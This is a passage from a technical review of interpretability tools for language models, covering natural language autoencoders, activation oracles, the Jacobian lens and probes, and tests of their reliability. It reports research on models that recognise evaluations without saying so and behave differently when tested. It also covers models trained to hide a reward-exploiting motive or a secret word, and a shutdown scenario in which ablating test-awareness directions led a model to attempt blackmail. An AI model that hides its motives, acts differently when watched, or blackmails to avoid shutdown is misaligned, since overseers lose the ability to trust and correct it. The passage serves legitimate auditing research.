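The description at the end of the carrot line also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses this example to warn that descriptions can be wrong. It advises reading them for themes and confirming any finding by other means.

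Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into claims and check each against the input text. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be correct.

They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this result suggests it should have gradually fallen.

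Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a less favourable trend. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. When they retrained NLAs for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. An index combining these two problems correlated with the share of variance recovered at 0.78 to 0.96. The two papers used different models and judges, which may explain why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one.

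An unsupported claim may still be true of the activation. For example, a description may include text that the model expects to come next. Even false claims can carry information. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two surnames resemble the right one. A language model given only the released NLAs' descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

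### Reconstruction and truth

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words that trigger an activation and then states the activation's supposed purpose, to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the stated purpose with a false one might not change the reconstruction score.

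The objective allows this. If *R* is the reconstructor, the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

depends on the text *z* only through the vector R(z). A true and a false description that lead to the same vector get the same score. If the vectors differ, the closer one wins, whichever description is true.

Lek and colleagues show that true information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly narrows it down to the first two. The reconstructor must guess a vector of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Every other allowed guess has the same average error, and the average would still be 2 without the description.

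Lek and colleagues therefore also gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and had it use the description to remove the noise, so that a description helps if it narrows down the possibilities. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims, but the reward still does not measure whether a description is true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with other extensions to the method. They also found that long training can worsen performance on some auditing tests, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful explainer.

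Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score measures. Their argument shows that false descriptions can score well, but not how often this happens. They ran no experiment of their own, and the deletion test covered only claims about the input text, so the error rate for claims about a model's plans or beliefs is unknown.

The developers can reply that they supported each case study with a separate method. Their best evidence is an experiment in which Opus 4.6 saw a reward rule favouring even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the resulting difference, which made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit in the rhyme experiment might simply have promoted the word "mouse", but this one replaced only the word for the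 incentive, so the description seems to have captured something that influences the choice of number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice but question whether it is a belief about rewards, because the added vector might act like a new instruction in the prompt. They propose testing a claim about a state's role by editing the claim and steering with the difference. The reward experiment used this same procedure, so their objection would apply to the proposed test too. Steering can show that a description points to something with the predicted effect, but it can't by itself distinguish a belief from an instruction or a disposition that has the same effect.

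The dispute matters most when the question is whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, because nobody can observe that suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than during real use. Steering the model towards or away from this suspicion raised or lowered the rate of these mentions as expected, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the model's state represented only how artificial a prompt looks.

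Omissions are also hard to interpret. In a blackmail test, the model sometimes openly stated its suspicion, but the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

### Reading the activation or reading the text

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model if the explainer has only recovered the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two earlier explainers. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has not been trained for the task, while LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains the model to answer questions about activations.

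The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when it received the question and the input text instead of the activations. The researchers also trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. These answers were at least as accurate as LIT's on four of the six kinds of question.

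The researchers then fine-tuned target models on facts about invented people, which the explainers could not have learned in their own training. When a person's attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by their name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the attributes, and to zero when they made up the attributes too.

This failure may be partly due to the activations. In a related test with at most ten possible answers to each question, even a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught invented facts to the explainer but not to the target model, so LIT's correct answers must have come from the explainer's own knowledge or from guessing. LIT still averaged 27% across the six questions, about the same as the 24% it averaged when both models had learned such facts.

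Despite these results, explainers can do more than read the input text. Activation oracles sometimes named a secret word that was absent from it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide similar evidence for NLAs. They took models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations on the same prompt, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the text was always the same, so the text could not have supplied the word.

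They also combined activations for single words, as in "king − man + woman". The descriptions included the expected fourth word, here "queen", in 80% to 87% of cases, but hardly ever the subtracted word. The descriptions therefore depend on the direction of the input vector, but their claims about a model's reasons could still be false.

### Oracles that miss a word

Explainers can also omit information that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* traces one such omission to the explainer's training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues to a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked each oracle to name the hidden words. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf" than the other oracles were.

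| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something closely related |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that were trained only on the word game and willingly gave clues. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle succeeded much less often in their secret-word test, but they used a different model and mixed the game with mostly ordinary chat. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse, and they differed less from one another.

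The activations must have contained enough information to identify the word, because the first oracle could usually name it. That information was also present inside the oracles that failed. A linear probe on a late layer could identify the word much better than chance, even though the oracle ranked it low among its possible outputs. Undoing the changes that fine-tuning had made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle made the word more likely again.

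The probes alone would be weaker evidence because, as the researchers warn, their probes of the target models may have detected a particular fine-tuned copy instead of the word itself. The experiment that removes the oracle's layer changes avoids this problem because it measures the word's probability in the oracle's output.

The blind spot was also specific to the word each oracle was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. A plausible reason is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly all the activations an oracle saw in training, but the oracle never needed that trace to answer the training questions, so it learned to ignore the word. If so, training an oracle on the model under investigation could make it miss what the auditor is looking for. The study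 covered only five words and one base model, so it does not show how common such blind spots are.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Secret words give researchers a known answer, but only in models trained to hide them. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a method for obtaining known answers about ordinary behaviour. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of many real user prompts, and a language model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. An AI agent then edits the prompt in several ways, collects new responses after each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

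In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min.

For max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the errors.

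Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. The labels therefore do not depend on the agent's explanation.

Another AI agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the original conversation. In some conditions, it could also send up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three models as the predicting agent.

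| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools also showed no benefit in tests with a second target model, different numbers of requests, and better instructions for using them.

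With the NLA, the agent was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect.

In one failure, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma requested information about a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was a default setting for another tool in the prompt, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. The agent instead inferred that the model had generated the name as a well-known example, because the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers and xqc is one. The activation may have represented a famous streamer, as the NLA's descriptions suggested, but the descriptions did not show where the model got the name.

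Such cases suggest that much of the gap arises because an NLA describes what an activation contains, whereas CHIVE measures what happens when the prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The NLA's output contained an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only three of them (0.6%). Weaker clues were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001. The experiment cannot show whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it.

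### From prompt edits to audits

Karvonen and colleagues defend predicting the effects of prompt edits as a test of interpretability tools, even though running an edit gives the answer directly. They treat the test as a substitute for audits in which no such check exists. Both the test and the audits involve explaining why a model behaved unexpectedly, and many of the edits work by changing how the model interprets its input. They argue that if a tool doesn't help where researchers can check the answer, that is a bad sign for harder cases.

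One reason for caution is that CHIVE selects behaviours whose causes a clean edit can isolate, but an audit may concern a cause that no edit isolates, such as the model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. The agent could also read the model's internal state but not change it, because changing it would come close to running the experiment. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

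The same kinds of tool have helped audit models with an implanted secret. Anthropic tested auditing agents on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted secret is easier to find because it appears in the tool's output but not in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

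Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, which CHIVE does not test. Karvonen and colleagues question how much NLAs add even for that purpose. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models without revealing the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the rigged calculator, it was always the first guess. They accept that NLAs could still be useful for searching large numbers of conversations for unusual activity. But an auditor trying to explain a particular behaviour will often already have the right hypothesis and need help distinguishing it from the wrong ones.

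## Hidden evaluation awareness: three kinds of method tested against a known label

An auditor may suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Developers usually check for this by having a language model search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

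Probes, lenses and oracles might detect this hidden recognition in a model's activations, but checking them requires a label for whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Asking the model doesn't provide this label, because the question changes the input. The prompt's origin doesn't provide it either, because users sometimes test chatbots and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

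### A marker for recognised tests

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print such a label. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose "X100" models add the section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B began to follow the rule, most reliably when its system prompt identified it as an X100 model.

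At this stage the model also discussed the rule openly, and 56% of its reasoning traces contained the sign. The researchers therefore had another model remove such passages from the transcripts, then trained the first model to prefer the edited versions. Afterwards, on a larger set of prompts, 0.5% of traces contained the sign. The table shows how often the final model printed the marker in its answers, with the X100 prompt alone and with one of two sentences added.

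| Dataset | Content | X100 prompt alone | "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation" | "You are not currently being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH | Reasoning problems | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| WildChat | Real conversations with a chatbot | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| EvalAwareBench | Harmful requests, most with added hints of a test | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% |
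| Triggers | Harmful tasks with added hints of a test | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The marker seems to track exam-like questions more than suspicion of the user. Donnelly and colleagues compared it with the original Qwen model's comments on the same prompts. The trained model printed the marker 72.4% of the time when those comments described the question as looking like a test item, and 16.5% of the time otherwise. When the comments expressed suspicion that the user was testing the model, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 23.7% otherwise.

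The second training stage may have contributed to this. The researchers kept benchmark transcripts that contained the marker and user conversations that did not, and several of the benchmarks consist of exam-style questions. But format can't be the whole explanation, because adding one sentence cut the rate on MMLU from 99.7% to 0.1% with the questions unchanged. That sentence may have changed what the model believed about its situation or worked as an instruction to leave the marker out.

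### The Jacobian lens

One of the three kinds of method compared is the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words that the activation tends to make the model say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it.

A small change to an activation at layer ℓ alters the final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects for very small changes. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

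J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and applies the model's usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where *norm* rescales the vector and *W* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose an activation is (2, 0), the later layers on average swap the two numbers, and the output step scores the word "test" by the second number. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "test" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (0, 2), so it gives "test" a score of 2.

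Averaging over many prompts identifies what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one context. But effects that differ in sign between contexts can cancel out. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their scenario, the model has access to company emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens returned "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the directions for 28 tokens of this kind, including "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of responses describing the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

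Some fall in explicit remarks is expected, because the lens defines these directions by their effect on what the model says. The blackmail attempts are better evidence that the directions carry information that influences the model's actions. But in most cases the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was not its only reason for behaving well.

### Probes, lens and oracle on the same prompts

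Donnelly and colleagues fitted all their methods to the original Qwen model, in which the marker has no special meaning, and then applied them to the trained one. This imitates the situation of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

Ten of the methods are probes. Four of these are differences between average activations on contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The other six were trained to detect the point in the original model's reasoning just before it mentioned a test. The 22 lens readouts measure how highly the lens scores words such as "exam" and "benchmark", and some subtract its score for words such as "customer" and "deployment". The activation oracle was asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

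The table shows how well four of these readouts separated prompts that led to the marker from prompts that did not. All four use the last token before the model starts to reason. The contrast probe uses 16 pairs of prompts. Each of the other three columns shows the readout with the highest median AUC of its kind.

| Benchmark | Contrast probe | Best probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout |
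|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The best method changes with the benchmark. On WildChat, the lens and the best probe did well, while the oracle was little better than guessing. On EvalAwareBench, the oracle came first and the probe was at chance. So each method failed to detect something that another detected at the same token. On Triggers, none of these methods was clearly better than chance.

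The medians are probably too high for all three families, because the researchers picked the best of many readouts using the same benchmarks. They also scored 12 neutral directions in the same way as the probes. The 95th percentile of those scores had a median of 0.692 across the benchmarks, above the best probe's 0.661. The probe's overall result could therefore be due to chance, though this comparison of medians doesn't rule out a real signal on WildChat.

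The oracle's training may also have added little. Without that training, the ordinary Qwen model answered the same question with an AUC of 0.294 on EvalAwareBench. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the answers carry information but in the wrong direction. Reversing them gives 0.706, almost the same as the trained oracle's 0.702. Reversing the answers on all four benchmarks gives a median of about 0.64, compared with 0.632 for the oracle. Training may mainly have taught the oracle which way to answer, which is still useful to an auditor who has no labels to check the direction.

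Even that direction changed with token position. On EvalAwareBench, the oracle's AUC fell from 0.702 at the last token before the reasoning to 0.332 at the start of the reasoning. A belief about being tested is unlikely to reverse that quickly, so the readout probably reflected something else at one or both positions.

### Flaws in the label

The first word of each prompt explains the high scores on BBH. It is always "Answer" or "Make", and it alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A method can therefore score well without detecting whether the model recognizes a test. At the first token of the request, the oracle readout scored 0.967 with no added system prompt and 0.103 with the X100 prompt. It distinguished the two words in both cases, but which word it associated with evaluation depended on the system prompt.

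On other benchmarks, the label may be partly random because it comes from a single response per prompt. Donnelly and colleagues used one response because the overall marker rate hardly changed when they generated eight, but the overall rate can stay steady even if different prompts receive the marker each time.

Their figures allow a rough check. On EvalAwareBench, the average rate for 200 prompts was 11.9%. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of producing a marker, the overall rate would vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of

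√(0.119 × 0.881 / 200) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The observed figure was 1.9. On BBH, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, but the observed figure was 1.1. The marker therefore seems to depend mostly on the prompt in BBH, while chance may play a large part in EvalAwareBench. Eight repetitions are too few for a precise estimate. But if the label is this noisy, no method that reads the activations before the response could reach an AUC near 1.

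The AUCs also measure only differences within a benchmark. MMLU is absent from the table because almost every question led to the marker. A probe that reliably distinguished exam questions from casual conversation might be useful to an auditor, but these AUCs would not reflect that ability.

The scores may also be low because the methods were fitted to the original model, and training could then have changed how the model represents evaluation. A probe trained directly on the marker would show how much information about the label the activations contain, but none of the ten was trained that way. Steering experiments suggest, however, that the old directions kept some of their meaning.

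### Reading a direction and steering with it

The contrast probe predicts the marker at about chance overall, but steering with its direction changes how often the model prints the marker. Adding the direction steers the model towards evaluation, and subtracting it steers the model towards deployment. The table compares the results under the X100 prompt.

| Benchmark | AUC when reading | Marker rate without steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
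|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| BBH | 0.931 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

On Triggers, the direction did not predict the marker, but steering with it raised the marker rate almost tenfold. On BBH, the direction predicted the marker very well, probably because of the prompt's opening word, but steering towards evaluation had no effect.

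These results are compatible. Suppose a model prints the marker when *x* + *y* is greater than 3, where *x* is 1 on every ordinary prompt and *y* varies between 0 and 4. Reading *x* doesn't help predict which prompts lead to the marker, because *x* never changes. But adding 3 to *x* makes the marker appear on almost every prompt. This is the reverse of the case Guo and colleagues described, in which a probe could read a coordinate that had no effect on the output.

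The AUC of 0.485 therefore means that prompts with and without the marker hardly differed along this direction at the layer and token where the researchers read it. The direction could still be relevant to the marker. Steering showed that a large enough push along the direction changes the output, but not that differences along it normally determine whether the marker appears.

The two tests also used the direction at different layers. Donnelly and colleagues read it at layer 14, which they chose using the original model's remarks about tests. They steered at six layers, between 8 and 28 when steering one way and between 20 and 40 when steering the other, and chose these layers by their effect on the trained model's marker. This gave steering an advantage, because its layers were tuned to the outcome. Reading the direction at the layers that worked best for steering would be a fairer comparison.

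The steering comparison tested five directions, none of them random, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the activations in general. But that can't easily explain why adding and subtracting a direction had opposite effects. The choice of direction also mattered. On separate WildChat prompts with a marker rate of 4.4% before steering, steering towards evaluation with the contrast probe's direction raised the rate to 23.6%. The direction from the probe with the highest AUC raised it only to 12.9%, the smallest increase of the five.

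### How training changes what the tools find

All these results come from one model trained in one way. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) tested how much the training method matters by training the same behaviour into models in several ways. They built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

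The researchers used seven training recipes. They trained some models on example conversations, some on documents describing the quirk, and some on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each of these three recipes also had a version with unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, they mixed the preference pairs into the original model's training data, where the pairs made up less than 2.5% of the total. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

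A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so they adjusted the training until the different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. They then compared activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In the main tests, each tool used the difference between the organism's activations and those of a reference model without the quirk.

The ranking of recipes varied with the tool, the quirk and the base model, and could even change between neighbouring layers. The next table shows logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models at the last two layers. Each score is the total probability of relevant words among the lens's top 100 tokens, averaged over positions.

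| Training data | How often the quirk appears | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |
| Conversations and unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Preference pairs | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Preference pairs and unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs within the original training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |

The model trained only on conversations was the easiest to read at the last layer and the hardest at the layer before it. Two auditors using the same tool could therefore disagree about which model shows clearer signs of the quirk if they chose different layers. When no reference model was subtracted, the scores at both layers were below 0.0001 for all five models.

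The most consistent result for oracles and steering was that models with the quirk built into their original training were the hardest or second-hardest to read. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

Szablewski and colleagues also passed the quirks on to new "student" models by training them on an existing organism's conversations. At similar quirk rates, the oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts for students and 41.1% for directly trained organisms. The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, and that students don't pick up this style because they see only the organism's ordinary responses. If so, some of the apparent success of interpretability tools may come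 from detecting traces of the training data.

Sparse autoencoders revealed almost nothing about a quirk when the prompts were unrelated to it. To estimate how often a judge would see relevant features by chance, the researchers had it look for each quirk in models trained with a different one. Only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the resulting threshold, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). This result comes from one sparse autoencoder on one small model.

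Training can also damage an organism in ways that affect how well the tools work. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalysed 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores). An organism can show its quirk at the intended rate but give repetitive, broken answers to ordinary questions, and a tool that fails on it might work on an undamaged model. However, with only 19 organisms and three quirks, the effect of damage is hard to separate from the effects of the training recipe and the quirk.

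A larger experiment by Wang and colleagues had less uniform results. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They audited the 163 versions that showed their bias reliably enough. For the gender bias, the Jacobian lens returned fewer relevant words in models with better general chat ability (correlation −0.40). For the race bias, it returned more in models with higher medical accuracy (correlation +0.49). These results show that a higher-quality model organism isn't always easier to interpret, though they don't strictly contradict each other because the correlations use different measures of quality.

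To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained).

In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers at q = 0.8 was about the same as after full training, but at q = 0.6 and below it fell under the researchers' threshold. Moving towards the original weights also brought the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning closer to those of the original model. Researchers can use this method to vary the side effects of training while keeping the planted behaviour nearly constant.

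Training the evaluation-awareness model also had side effects. Its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.4% on MMLU and from 85.9% to 81.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its median response on BBH, including the reasoning, shrank from 2,445 tokens to 486, probably because the edited transcripts it was trained to prefer were shorter. Most of the methods in the comparison read the model just before this reasoning begins, and they were trained on a model that reasoned at much greater length. A different training recipe could therefore change which method performs best, even if the new model printed the marker on the same prompts.

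## Tests that tell a property of the model from a fault of the method

When the probes, lens and oracle gave different results for the evaluation-awareness model, the possible causes included a noisy label, the choice of layer and the model's training. Five tests can separate causes like these. The table lists them in the order to run them, simplest first, because a conflict that disappears early needs no further explanation.

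| Test | Result that points to the methods | Result that points to the model | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the questions | The conflict disappears | The conflict remains | Shared settings can produce a shared error |
| Rerun each method | Repeated runs of one method differ as much as the two methods do | The two methods differ much more than repeated runs do | A stable method can be wrong every time |
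| Randomise the network | A random network gives the same result | Only the trained network gives it | Random networks preserve much of the input |
| Use known answers | One method misses the known answer | Both methods find it, but still conflict on the real model | The test case may not resemble the real one |
| Intervene | One explanation predicts the wrong effects | No explanation of that form can predict all the effects | Backup pathways and unusual states distort the effects |

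### Match the questions

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step check for two attribution methods that give conflicting scores:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. Scores for a probability are not comparable with scores for log-odds, and scores for pixels are not comparable with scores for regions.
2. Compare the methods' notions of absence and their baselines.
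3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not explain the conflict.

In the third step, the investigator can sometimes use an exact answer. A model with 10 features has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of features, so exact Shapley values are practical to compute. With 30 features there are over a billion subsets, so the investigator has to use a larger sample instead.

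Deletion and Shapley values pass this check on the function 2a + 3bc but still rank the inputs differently because b and c interact. The disagreement therefore comes from a property of the model, as the check indicates.

The check is less decisive for Shapley values and integrated gradients on 2a + 3bc². They also pass, although they differ only in how they divide the credit for the joint term, 3bc². Sarpong and Commey's broader principle would exclude this comparison because it also requires methods to share a path.

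Using the same settings for both methods can also hide an error. If both fill deleted patches of a radar image with its darkest value, the patches look like water, which may distort both maps in the same way.

### Rerun each method

Many methods involve random choices, so an investigator needs to know how much each method's results vary between runs before comparing it with another. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by changing one source of randomness at a time. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model fixed and drew new background examples, which SHAP uses to fill in absent features. In another, they retrained the model and kept SHAP's settings fixed.

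Retraining generally changed the explanations more on small datasets, while new background examples changed them more on large ones. Only the changes from new background examples are relevant to a conflict about one model, because retraining produces a different model.

The largest changes appeared on a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers. With a neural network and 100 background examples, two runs of SHAP on the same prediction ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. If LIME and SHAP ranked different features first for 45% of these borrowers, that would be little evidence that the methods differ, since two runs of SHAP disagree almost as often.

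The amount of disagreement also depends on how it is measured. Hwang and colleagues calculated how much two explanations would differ if their scores or rankings were partly random. Almost no pairs of runs exceeded this reference level when the measure was the distance between the lists of scores. But when the measure was which features were in the top three, up to 49% of pairs exceeded it on the credit dataset with random background examples. A tiny change can reverse the order of two features with scores of 0.101 and 0.099. An investigator should therefore use the same measure to compare runs of one method as to compare different methods.

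A method can be stable without being accurate. One variant of SHAP replaces the random background examples with a few cluster centres, which makes repeated runs much more alike. For a decision tree on the credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features with those from a run that used the full training data. The difference exceeded the reference level for 89% of the stable variant's explanations, but only 6% of those from random sampling. This difference is not necessarily an error, because changing the background also changes the quantity being estimated. Investigators should therefore report variation across seeds separately from variation across settings.

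Sometimes explanations clearly vary more between methods than between training runs. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict which immune receptors recognise which protein fragments. Explanations stayed similar when the researchers retrained a model with three random seeds, but two explanation methods could give different accounts of the same model. Chance differences in training are therefore unlikely to explain those conflicts. The researchers suggest the methods may differ in quality, and they analysed each model mainly with the method they considered most reliable.

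### Randomise the network

If a method gives the same explanation for a trained network and for one with random weights, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for image attribution methods in 2018. One replaces the model's weights with random values, either layer by layer or all at once. The other trains a new model on shuffled labels. In both cases, the attributions should change substantially.

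According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the published results, plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which alters the rule for passing gradients back through the network, failed both. That failure is a good reason to distrust guided backpropagation when it conflicts with integrated gradients. But the tests cannot settle a conflict between plain gradients and integrated gradients, since both pass. Results can also depend on the software, the architecture and the dataset.

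*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

To run the test, the investigator applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, and gives each result a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

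p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even if no copy matches or beats the trained network, the result is barely significant at the usual 5% level.

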